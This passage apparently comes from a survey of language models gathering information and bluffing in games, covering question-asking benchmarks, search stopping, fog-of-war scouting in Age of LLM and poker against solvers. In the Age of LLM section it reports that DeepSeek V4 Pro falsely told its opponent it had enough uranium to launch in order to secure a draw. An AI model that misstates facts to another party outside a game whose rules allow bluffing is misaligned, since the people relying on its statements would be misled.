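The rise from 23% to 94% is weak evidence of how well the model estimates probabilities, because nobody could follow the rule without knowing the odds. The rise from 20% to 94% is more informative because it shows that even a small model can weigh a look against its price if it has the numbers and can write out the calculation.

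The rule is not always optimal. If the three boxes are equally likely and γ is 0.45, guessing immediately has an expected reward of 1/3, while checking one box first has an expected reward of 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30. A player following the rule would still check. Average reward is therefore a better measure here than agreement with the rule.

In ordinary tasks, nobody tells the model the odds. Ding and colleagues also gave Qwen 1,000 factual questions, which it could answer from memory or, for a smaller reward, after looking up a passage. It was right 22.6% of the time from memory and 57.8% after a lookup. If a lookup halves the reward, looking up earns about 0.29 on average, so the model should answer from memory only when it is more than 29% sure. But Qwen's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. A statistical correction fitted on other questions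 reduced this gap to 3 points. Putting the corrected confidence in the prompt raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

In a third task, the model had to read a data file in an unknown format, with a hint in the file name. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked. Ordinary training on the final reward raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model always tested first, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. Ding and colleagues then trained a version that also saw a small separate program's predictions of the likely formats. This version adjusted the order of its actions to the penalties and averaged 0.268. These gains are much smaller than in the box game, partly because the predictions were uncertain.

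*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that when models chose experiments, their stated intention to explore had almost no connection with how novel their choices were. The two matched better when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

### Putting a price on each question

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently between the language model and a program. The model estimates the probability of each hidden state, predicts the possible answers to each question and revises its estimates after each answer. The program then calculates each question's value of information and subtracts its price, and the agent asks only if the result is positive. The Battleship program instead ranks questions by how much information they provide, measured in bits.

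Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on twenty questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. It did worse when questions were expensive, as in these results for Gemini on a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis:

| Price per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
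|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

At the highest price, the agent paid more for some questions than they were worth. The program subtracts the price correctly, so Gemini's estimates most likely made the answers seem more useful than they were. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

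*The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) scores each action in simulated diagnosis by its expected information gain minus λ times its cost, where λ is a constant. If a lab test gives 0.5 bits and costs 10, and a question gives 0.3 bits and costs 2, the test scores higher when λ is 0.01 (0.40 to 0.28), but the question scores higher when λ is 0.05 (0.20 to 0). Someone has to choose λ, and no value is right for every decision because bits don't measure payoffs.

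These methods repeat their calculations every turn, which can be expensive. Choosing among several candidate questions raised the cost of playing Battleship with GPT-5 from $144 to $368. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) instead uses expected information gain to train a model on the game of twenty questions, so that it can ask good questions without the calculation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) also trains a model to imitate a Bayesian questioner, but finds no comparable improvement on tasks outside the training.

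### Do newer models ask better questions?

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tests six frontier models in a game where the questioner sees a set of paragraphs and must identify the secret one. The questioner gets only the minimum number of yes-or-no questions that could guarantee success, such as ten for 1,024 paragraphs. The same model answers the questions in a separate role, seeing only the secret paragraph. Over 408 games, the win rate was about what a 92.8% chance of success in each round would produce, which works out to 47% over ten rounds.

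The models almost never named a paragraph that the answers had ruled out, and those that got more information per question won more often. They seem to lose mainly because of problems with the questions and answers, not because they ignore what they have learned, as Llama and GPT-4o do in Battleship. Keeping track of a written list is also easier than working out where ships could fit.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that language models still have trouble deciding when to stop asking for information. The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and a range of open models on problems with a known number of missing facts. When a logic problem lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number over four times as often as they overestimated it. No model correctly named the missing pair more than 40% of the time. When the models could ask for facts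 one at a time, they often answered too early, although there was no penalty for asking.

Huang and colleagues also gave different models the same finished game of twenty questions and asked each to name the target. Some models did much better than others with the same answers, so using the answers is a separate skill from asking the questions.

### Recognising a useless source and still using it

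Models can also search for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight actions in which to answer a question, using a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. At each step, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful and how likely the model was to succeed if it continued or if it answered now. This let them compare the model's judgement, expectations and actions.

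The models recognised a failing tool's results as useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered in at most 7% of cases, and most kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Mistaken expectations don't fully explain this. At 595 points where Llama-3.1-8B rated answering immediately as the better option, it answered only 32 times. The basic prompt didn't mention the action limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, which could have made further searching seem reasonable. But when Zhang and colleagues stated both, the smaller models still mostly waited until their last action to answer, even when given twice as many actions.

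Stating a penalty of 0.05 per search, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, didn't solve the problem either. The smaller models still waited until the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 now answered almost every question, but when it stopped depended little on what it had found. Written reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop much sooner, often before a tool that would have recovered had returned anything useful.

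The most reliable remedy was a rule in the harness that allowed the model only to answer once it had judged five results in a row useless. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without such help, but the rule still raised its success with a permanently broken tool from 40% to 51%.

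## How well do language models scout an opponent who moves unseen?

In Battleship, the ships don't move and the Spotter tries to help. An opponent on a map can move after being scouted, which makes the report out of date, and may be able to destroy the scout. Dark Hex is a very small game with this kind of opponent, and the only such game here in which researchers have directly scored a model's use of scouting.

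In Dark Hex, players take turns placing stones, and a player finds an opposing stone only by trying to play on its cell. Kingston and colleagues test models in positions where information could improve later play, and measure how much of that information's value a model's move captures. A player who best responds to the equilibrium posterior scores 1. Random legal moves score between 0.33 and 0.41 because a random move is often useful on the study's four-cell board.

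The informative scores were close to those of random play. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.39 when its prompt included recent hands, which is 8% of the way from random play to the maximum. Mistral-Nemo scored 0.43 with or without recent hands, about 5% of the way. These scores are averages, and the results varied by opponent. Qwen did better than random against two of its four opponents and worse against the other two. Mistral did better than random against one opponent, worse against another, and repeated a single line of play against the remaining two.

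Two other readings, for Qwen without memory and OLMo-2-13B with recent hands, were a perfect 1.00. Each model made the same moves regardless of what it had seen, and those moves happened to capture the information. In its other runs, OLMo never reached a position where information had any value.

A low score doesn't prove that a model plays badly, either. The equilibrium strategy almost never reaches the positions where information matters, and it plays at random when it does, so it would score only 0.37. A better test needs a board small enough to solve but still competitive. Kingston and colleagues call finding one an open problem, because the first player can always win on a 3×3 board and the number of states grows steeply with board size.

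### A hidden base and a secret stockpile

Larger map games use fog of war, which hides everything outside the range of a player's own units and buildings. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, play 54 matches on a map of 13 by 7 squares. Each turn, a model can give up to three orders to build, move or attack. The drone, one of the units, can't attack and is useful only for scouting. It costs 2 credits, the same as a mine that earns 3 credits a turn. Players start with 5 credits, so buying a drone early leaves them much less to spend on mines.

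A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by launching a nuclear bomb. To launch, a player needs 25 uranium, a finished silo and at least one sighting of the enemy base. If both players launch on the same turn, both lose. Each player's uranium total is secret, and no scout can reveal it.

The launch rule forces models to scout, but it is easy to satisfy. The prompt that Ricci published gives the coordinates of both bases, so a model doesn't have to search for the enemy's. A drone moves three squares a turn and reveals everything within three squares, which brings the enemy base into view in two or three turns. Collecting the 25 uranium takes much longer. A player with one mine at home and another on the central deposit gets 2 a turn and needs 13 turns. No model launched before turn 16. A model can therefore send its drone at almost any point in the first dozen turns, so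 meeting the requirement doesn't show that it can time its scouting well.

The matches also can't show when models would choose to scout, because the prompt included the instruction "Scout with a drone early." The models built 251 drones, about a fifth of all units and 2.3 per player per match, but Ricci warns that the instruction may have increased this number. Ricci gives the timing for only one match, in which both players had seen the other's base by turn 5. Opponents destroyed at least 172 of the drones.

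It is also hard to judge whether the models used what they found. The harness starts each turn with a fresh prompt that lists the enemy buildings a model has discovered and when it last saw them, but leaves out enemy units that have moved out of view. A model that saw a tank two turns ago has no record of it unless it mentioned the tank in a message to its opponent. These matches therefore can't test whether models give less weight to old reports about moving units.

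Ricci uses illegal orders as an indirect measure of how well models keep track of the hidden map. The engine rejected 295 of 5,258 orders. Of those rejected, 101 involved a square the model couldn't see, 55 named a unit that didn't exist or belonged to someone else, and 14 were attacks on a square with no valid target. These three types make up 58% of the illegal orders.

Illegal orders are a poor measure of scouting. The engine rejects an order to build on a square if the model has just moved away the unit that was watching it, so some of the 101 errors may be mistakes about the sequence of moves. Some of the 55 may concern the model's own lost units. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate of illegal orders, 1.1%, but won only two of its five matches. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 5.6% and won all seven of its matches. Across the 15 models, those with fewer illegal orders tended to do slightly better,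 but the correlation of −0.35 could easily be due to chance.

Models won 46 of the 54 matches with the bomb and four with tanks. Three matches ended when a player accepted an ultimatum, and one ended in an agreed draw. Tank victories took 12.3 turns on average and nuclear victories 18.9, so models may have tried the faster route too rarely. Every nuclear victory involved only one launch. Ricci attributes this mostly to the rules, since the loser doesn't know a bomb is on its way.

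Scouting could have helped the losers, because a player can see the opponent's mines but not the opponent's uranium. Two mines that have each run for 12 turns have produced 24 uranium, so a player who has watched them knows that a launch is close and can attack the silo. Ricci doesn't report whether any model made this estimate. Two matches used a newer rule that warns a player of a launch if an enemy silo is in view, but neither loser had one in view at the decisive moment.

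Such an estimate might have changed the result of the drawn match. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a working silo and 24 uranium, one short of a launch. It told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 and offered peace. GLM had only 11 and accepted. A win is worth 3 points and a draw 1, so DeepSeek probably gave up a victory that was about a turn away. It couldn't see GLM's total, but a record of GLM's mines might have shown DeepSeek how far ahead it was.

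Even the basic results are preliminary. The models each played 3 to 15 matches, against different opponents, and the rules changed several times. In the first 18 matches, scouts couldn't reveal the enemy's mineral deposits.

### StarCraft II and Civilization

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players build bases and armies under fog of war. Several studies have tested language models on it, but they measure results and economic management rather than scouting. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2025) include scouting among the available orders and report win rates, spending, army size and technology. With GPT-4o-mini, their agent won 30% of 40 games against one of the harder built-in opponents, and 17.5% without its "exploration" component. This component prompts the model for new actions instead of reusing those from past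 victories, so the difference doesn't measure the value of scouting.

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests models on StarCraft II, Civilization and Stratego. It scores them on planning, fast decisions, social reasoning, teamwork and adaptation, but not on gathering information.

Counting scouting orders wouldn't be enough to judge how well a model scouts. In *Orak* (2025), another collection of video game tests, the smallest Llama models mostly repeated simple actions such as scouting and mining, with little sign of a plan. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a more purposeful match, in which an agent scouts, finds weaknesses, builds up its army and wins. But one win can't show that the agent would have played differently, or lost, without scouting.

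Models can also write a program that plays for them. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), a coding agent noticed that its StarCraft II program had used 46,824 of the 48,000 allowed steps to win one game, so it added a "search mode". The finished program won 14 of 16 test games, but that score doesn't show how much the search mode contributed.

In Civilization VI, a game about running an empire over hundreds of turns, a model can miss what an opponent is doing even when fog doesn't hide it. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an agent that plays through 76 software tools. A human player sees the map, alerts and scores at once, but the agent receives only what it requests. For example, it learns of an enemy soldier two tiles away only if it asks for a list of units that turn. In one game, the agent concentrated on science while France spread its religion across the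 map for 76 turns, even though the agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them.

The game has no penalty for these requests, so a penalty can't explain the failure, which the essay calls "the sensorium effect". It resembles the failure in Huang and colleagues' logic problems, where models answered without asking for all the facts they needed. Here, though, a human player would have had much of the missing information on the screen, so the failure is one of attention rather than of scouting through fog.

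*CivBench* (2026) gives its agents a long playbook that advises them to build a scout, let the game move it automatically, and explore at least 15% of the map by turn 25 and 50% by turn 100. An agent that meets these targets may be following instructions while the game chooses where the scout goes, so the share of the map explored is weak evidence about the agent's own judgement.

### A separate move for looking

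Reconnaissance Blind Chess would allow a cleaner test, because an evaluator can score where a player looks separately from how it moves. Under the rules in Johns Hopkins APL's *Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, players can't see the opponent's pieces, but before each move they choose a 3×3 area of the board and see exactly what is there. The opponent doesn't learn where they looked. A player who captures a piece isn't told what it was.

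To choose well where to look, a player needs to predict what the opponent is likely to do. Suppose White has made one of the 20 ordinary opening moves. If all 20 are equally likely, Black has a 40% chance of identifying the move by looking at ranks two to four of the a, b and c files (columns), where six of the pawn moves and two of the knight moves would be visible. Looking at the same ranks of the c, d and e files gives a 35% chance. But if White advances the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares 40% of the time each, and the other 18 moves share the remaining 20%, the chance falls to 9% for the first area and rises to 86% for the second.

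*Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024) notes that the set of possible boards can grow large when a player looks in the wrong places or the opponent plays erratically. Surprise attacks on the king, which would be suicidal in ordinary chess, also become important, so a player can't look only where the opponent usually moves. Nobody seems to have published results for language models in Reconnaissance Blind Chess. The game tests where a player looks, but not whether the player knows when a look is worth a sacrifice, because players give up nothing to look.

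### Programs trained for Stratego and Generals.io

Purpose-built programs show how well a machine can play when much more is hidden. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces fight, both players see what they are, and at least one piece leaves the board. A player can therefore scout with a low-ranking piece, but always reveals it and often loses it. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. The strongest poker methods need more computation as the number of possible hands grows, so they are impractical for Stratego.

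Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, avoid this cost with a program called Ataraxos that works from samples:

1. The program plays against itself, with no human examples, and learns to choose moves and predict who will win.
2. A second network, the belief network, studies those games and learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see.
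3. During a match, the program draws possible arrangements from the belief network, with likelier ones coming up more often.
4. It plays out its candidate moves under each arrangement and estimates how good each move is.
5. It makes the better moves more probable and then picks one at random with the new probabilities.

The Battleship program also samples boards that fit the evidence, but it starts by treating them as equally likely, while the belief network learns how opponents tend to arrange and move their pieces. Ataraxos needs no separate formula for the value of scouting. If a move exposes a piece, later moves in the simulated game can use that information, so the estimate for that move should include the benefit.

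The program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to study how it played, while the program didn't adapt to him. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

Generals.io is a faster game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player expands across the map and tries to capture the other's general, which starts in an unknown place. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has. Players can learn from changes in these totals without scouting. For example, taking a neutral castle uses 40 to 50 soldiers, so a sudden drop of that size in the opponent's total without a battle suggests that the opponent has taken one.

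Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. The network receives the current view, a memory of important discoveries and the opponent's totals for the last 512 turns. It has no separate belief network. Over two months on the public ladder, it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

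Straka and colleagues examined one of the network's attention heads to see whether the network forms something like a belief about the general's location. An attention head determines how much weight each part of the input gets. They divided the board into an 8×8 grid of patches and recorded which patch got the most weight from this head over 2,048 games.

| Stage of the game | Correct patch | Correct or neighbouring patch |
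|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| After finding the general | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

In one game, the attention narrowed towards a single area although the agent had seen nothing new. Straka and colleagues suggest that the agent may have treated the lack of an attack as evidence, because an opponent who started nearby would already have arrived. They don't show that the agent uses this information to choose its moves. Sobotka and colleagues had to test whether language models do this.

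These programs learned from enormous numbers of games, whereas the language models in *Age of LLM* had only the rules and the current position. The comparison therefore shows how much skill is possible in such games, but not how quickly a language model could acquire it. Both programs' win rates also depend on fighting and planning, so they don't measure scouting alone.

### An experiment that would isolate scouting

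Only the Dark Hex score measures a model's use of scouting separately from the rest of its play against an opponent, and the informative scores come from two small models on a four-cell board. The other results don't show whether current models scout well, because nobody has compared the same model in the same position with and without the chance to look.

That comparison would be simple to run. An evaluator could save a set of positions from a game such as Ricci's and have a model play each one many times under three sets of rules. In the first, the model can't build drones, so the harness would have to treat the enemy base as already found, or the model could not launch. In the second, drones are free and don't use up an order. In the third, drones have a price, which the evaluator varies.

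The difference in win rate between the first two versions measures how much the model gains from scouting. If it gains nothing, it may be looking in the wrong places or failing to use what it finds. A fourth version, in which the harness gives the model a useful report it didn't request, would distinguish between these explanations. The priced version would show whether the model stops buying drones when they cost more than they are worth. Some positions should have a best move that no report could change, so that a model doesn't look skilful just by always scouting.

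The opponent should be a fixed program that has no access to which version it is playing. Otherwise it might adjust its play for a scout, and the comparison would measure that adjustment too. The prompt should state the price of a drone without advising when to use one.

If scouting raised a model's win rate from 50% to 60%, the evaluator would need about 200 games per version for the difference to equal two standard errors. Testing four versions with a single price would therefore take 800 full games, which would cost about $1,160 at the $1.45 per match that Ricci's matches cost for GPT-5.5.

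## Do language models bluff, and answer bluffs, at the right rate?

A bluff is a bet, bid or offer that represents more strength than the player has. In Kuhn poker, a player who always bets with the King and bets a third of the time with the Jack makes calling and folding equally good for an opponent with the Queen. The same reasoning gives the right rates of bluffing and calling for a bet of any size.

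### The two rates

Suppose the pot holds P chips and a player bets B on the last round. The player has either a strong hand that beats any caller or a bluff that loses to any caller. If a share b of the bets are bluffs, a caller wins P + B with probability b and loses B otherwise. Calling breaks even when

b(P + B) = (1 − b)B, which gives b = B / (P + 2B)

If the player bluffs more than this, the opponent should call every time. If the player bluffs less, the opponent should fold every time.

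The calling rate comes from the bluffer's side. A bluff wins P when the opponent folds and loses B when the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with frequency c, a bluff breaks even when

(1 − c)P = cB, which gives c = P / (P + B)

With a pot of 2 and a bet of 1, a quarter of bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call two thirds of the time. With a bet as large as the pot, a third should be bluffs, and the opponent should call half the time. Bigger bets allow more bluffs because the caller risks more to win the same pot.

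The formulas are exact only when no more cards or bets are to come and a bluffing hand would lose if the player checked. Earlier in a hand of hold'em, weak hands may still improve, so a player can profitably bet with more of them.

### The same rates in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has a pot of 2 and a bet of 1. At equilibrium, both players bet with a King three times as often as with a Jack, so a quarter of their bets are bluffs, as the formula requires.

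The calling rate is harder to see because it is an average over different cards. A second player who faces a bet always calls with the King, never with the Jack, and a third of the time with the Queen. A first player who bluffs with the Jack is equally likely to face the Queen or the King, so the chance of a call is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3.

At these rates, a bluff with the Jack earns no more than a check, but bluffing increases what the player wins with the King. In one equilibrium, the first player always checks, then calls a bet a third of the time when holding the Queen. A second player with the King wins one chip from a Jack and an average of 4/3 from a Queen, or 7/6 overall. If the second player never bluffs and the first player knows it, the first player always folds the Queen and the King wins only one chip. The second player gets the King in a third of hands, so never bluffing loses them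 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is their entire advantage in the game.

Never bluffing loses the second player no chips if the first player doesn't notice and keeps calling with a third of their Queens. Bluffing or calling at the wrong rate loses chips only when the opponent adapts to it.

Betting the wrong hand loses chips straight away. If the second player bets with the Queen after a check, an opponent with the Jack folds and one with the King calls, so the bet loses half a chip on average, while checking would have broken even.

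A player can also answer bluffs badly. If the first player always folds the Queen, they call only with the King, which is half the time when the opponent holds the Jack. Bluffing with the Jack is then half a chip better on average than checking, so the opponent should bluff every time.

### Losses against a near-perfect hold'em player

Provost and colleagues' solver, GTO Wizard AI, plays close to equilibrium in two-player no-limit hold'em. The table shows how many big blinds language models lost to it per hundred hands, adjusted for luck with AIVAT. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands without a calculator or other tools. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from *PokerSkill*, which tested them against the same opponent with a similarly basic prompt.

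| Player | Loss per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | 16.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | 17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 | 2.3 |
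| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | 60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 7.6 |
| *Program that always folds* | 64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 107.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 189.7 | 15.3 |
| *Program that always checks or calls* | 241.0 | 13.4 |

The first seven results are too close to rank with confidence. But models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and much of that improvement comes from reasoning. GPT-5.4 lost about 40 fewer big blinds per hundred hands with reasoning than without. GPT-4o and Grok 4 did about as well as a program that folds every hand.

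Some losses began with a misread card. GPT-5.3 described about 2% of its hands as suited (both cards of one suit) when they weren't, or the reverse. The published examples suggest that the card notation caused these mistakes. Poker players write "Q9s" for a suited queen and nine, while the harness wrote the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s". In all five published examples of a suit mistake, the second card was a spade, so dropping the first suit letter turned the hand into the usual name for a suited one. This is a simpler explanation than that of Provost and colleagues, who treat the mistakes as a failure to keep track of the game. A harness that spelled out the suits might prevent many of these errors.

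Other misreadings can't be explained this way. *PokerSkill* quotes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, and the shared cards were 5, 4, 3, 4 and 3. The model had a full house but described its hand as a king and queen with no pair.

The models also bet too predictably. When the solver opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with the very best starting hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this could fold whenever GPT-5.3 raised again. Provost and colleagues found that the models choose the best action for the hand they hold, without accounting for the other hands they might hold in the same position. The models mix their actions much less than the solver does.

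The solver never exploits this, so the losses in the table come from actions that are wrong for the hand, such as betting with the wrong cards or folding when a call was right. The models would probably lose more against an opponent who adapted.

### Asking for the frequencies

Researchers can measure frequency errors by asking a model for its probabilities instead of a single move. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations this way, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4. The researchers gave each model a hold'em position, asked for a probability for each action, and compared the response with a commercial solver's answer.

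The models' most likely action matched the solver's 57.2% of the time. The probability they gave each action differed from the solver's by 0.211 on average. When there are two or three actions to choose from, this means between a fifth and a third of the total probability would have to shift to other actions to match the solver.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both further from the solver at their high reasoning settings than at their low ones (0.186 versus 0.158 for GPT-5.5). Perhaps a model that reasons its way to one best action then gives that action too much probability. That would also explain why reasoning helps so much against a solver that doesn't adapt.

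In one example, the model held a ten and a nine, the shared cards were 8, 6 and 5, and the opponent had raised. The model put most of its probability on folding. The solver never folds this hand, because any seven completes a straight. It sometimes calls and sometimes raises again.

Wang and colleagues then gave the models a short rule for each position, explaining what separates the model's hand from another that the solver plays differently in the same situation. They found the other hand with a small decision tree trained on more than 250 million solver decisions. In the example above, the rule contrasted the ten and nine with a jack and four, which the solver folds. With these rules, the average difference fell to 0.100 and agreement on the top action rose to 76.1%. Providing the solver's numerical summaries without the rule made the models worse, with an average difference of 0.256.

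The rules improved frequencies as well as the choice of action. Wang and colleagues found that even when a model had already picked the right top action with a less complete explanation, the full rule reduced the remaining error by 39%. A model can therefore pick the best action and still take it at the wrong rate. The method needs the solver to find a suitable contrast for each hand, so the result doesn't show that a model could work out the frequencies alone.

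### Counting bluffs at a full table

In its seven-player games, *Poker Arena* counts a bet or raise as a bluff if it comes after the first three shared cards appear and the player has less than a 35% chance of winning. Grok 4 made six bluffs in 1,000 hands, which was 5.5% of its bets and raises at that stage. Its hand was similarly weak in 10.5% of its calls.

The formula gives 25% bluffs for a half-pot bet on the last round, so 5.5% looks very low. But the comparison is rough, because the 5.5% figure also covers earlier rounds and hands with several opponents. The models' styles also differ widely, with Grok 4 betting or raising 3.34 times for every call and Kimi K2 only 0.69 times.

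Grok 4 nevertheless received the highest bluffing score of the seven models, 0.83 out of 1, but this reflects the score's design more than Grok's bluffing. The share of bluffs that made everyone fold counts for 40% of the score, more than any other part. An opponent who defends correctly folds to a half-pot bluff only a third of the time, so the easiest way to score well is to bluff rarely and only when a fold is likely. Another 15% depends on the rate of weak calls divided by the rate of bluffs, so this part falls when a model bluffs more. Six bluffs are also too few for any conclusion, and *Poker Arena* sets a minimum of 20 for a reliable score.

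Rankings from tournaments between models have a related weakness. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a two-player hold'em tournament for 2 to 4 February 2026 between the top eight models on Kaggle's poker leaderboard. If all the models in such a tournament bluff too little, the best response is to fold more often than would be right against a player who bluffs at the right rate. A model could therefore finish first while bluffing too little and folding too much, and lose heavily to such a player.

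### Rules that help a model choose

*PokerSkill* tries to improve a model's play without training it or giving it a solver. At each decision, an ordinary program does the following:

1. It reads the cards and labels the situation, using 23 classes of hand and about 60 patterns of betting.
2. It looks up advice that poker experts have written for that situation. Before any shared cards appear, this includes a table of which hands to raise, call or fold.
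3. It gives the hand an "attack" budget and a "defence" budget, which limit how much betting the hand can make or face. Larger bets use up more of the budget.
4. It lists the reasonable actions and bet sizes, and the language model chooses among them.

The program removes most chances to misread a card and rules out many poor choices of hand. For instance, a medium pair may have the budget to call one bet but not three. *PokerSkill* calls itself solver-free because no solver runs during play, but the experts who wrote the advice had studied solver strategies for years.

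| Player | Loss per 100 hands, basic prompt | Loss per 100 hands, with PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | 13.2 ± 2.5 | 5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 4.4 | 8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 ± 2.8 | 8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules with no language model | – | 13.2 ± 1.9 |

The last row shows a program that always takes the first action on the list. It does exactly as well as GPT-5.5 alone. GPT-5.5 with the rules does better than both, by more than two standard errors, so the model and the rules each contribute something. The results for the two Claude models are too uncertain to show that either model adds anything to the rules.

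The rules have less effect on frequency. In one published hand, GPT-5.5 had a worthless five and four on the last round, with 28 big blinds in the pot. The listed options were a bluff, a small bet and a check, and it bluffed with a bet of 21 big blinds. At that size, 21/(28 + 42) = 30% of its bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call 57% of the time. The prompt instead calculated the share of bluffs as the bet divided by the pot plus the bet, or 21/(28 + 21) = 43%. That is the correct ratio of bluffs to strong bets, but the prompt mistakenly gave it as the share of all bets. Elsewhere, the prompt correctly recommended two strong bets for every bluff when betting the size of the pot.

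### When the explanation and the move disagree

Lin and colleagues looked for errors in what models write before they act. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, wrote that a ten and a three were weak and that folding was best, but then raised. Lin and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap". In another hand, GPT-4o wrote that a king and a ten were too weak to play, although they had about a 60% chance of winning.

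To measure these errors, they had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 explanations per model from 0 to 2. One grade was for sound strategic reasoning, one for correct facts and one for whether the move followed from the explanation. These are the results for Leduc poker:

| Model | Strategy | Facts | Move follows from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
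| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

The knowing-doing gap is the smallest of the three problems for every model. Most moves followed from the models' explanations, but the explanations were often wrong. One of the models under test was also the grader, and it gave itself the highest marks for facts and consistency.

The gap looks much smaller in Lin and colleagues' study than in Kingston and colleagues', perhaps because Lin and colleagues' models gave their explanation and move in one reply rather than in response to two separate prompts. An explanation can also agree with a move even if it includes no estimate of the opponent's hand.

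Better explanations didn't guarantee better play. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 expert-style examples and then rewarded it for moves that a solver favoured. Its strategy grade rose to 1.93, above o4-mini's, but its grade for facts reached only 1.06. It had learned to explain moves like a professional faster than it had learned to evaluate a hand. Over 100 games of Leduc against each of four game programs, it lost an average of 40.5 chips, while o4-mini lost 2.6.

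They then trained the same model to query a solver for the best action and the chance of winning. This version, ToolPoker, lost only 3 chips to an equilibrium program in 100 games of Leduc and 5 in 100 games of limit hold'em. Because the solver chooses the move, the result shows that the model can use a tool reliably, but it is little evidence of how well the model itself judges when to bluff.

### Liar's Poker

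Liar's Poker resembles Liar's Dice, and Wall Street traders played it in the 1980s with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player has a private row of digits and makes bids, such as "four 2s", on how often a digit appears in all the rows together. The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder can accept or make one higher bid, called a rebid. The players then count the digits. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is true and pays one to each if it is false.

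Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly to play a small version in which each player has three digits, all 1s, 2s or 3s. Solly learned by playing against itself, using a method that other researchers had developed for Stratego. These are its results in two-player games:

| Opponent | Hands | Hands Solly won | Solly's profit per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
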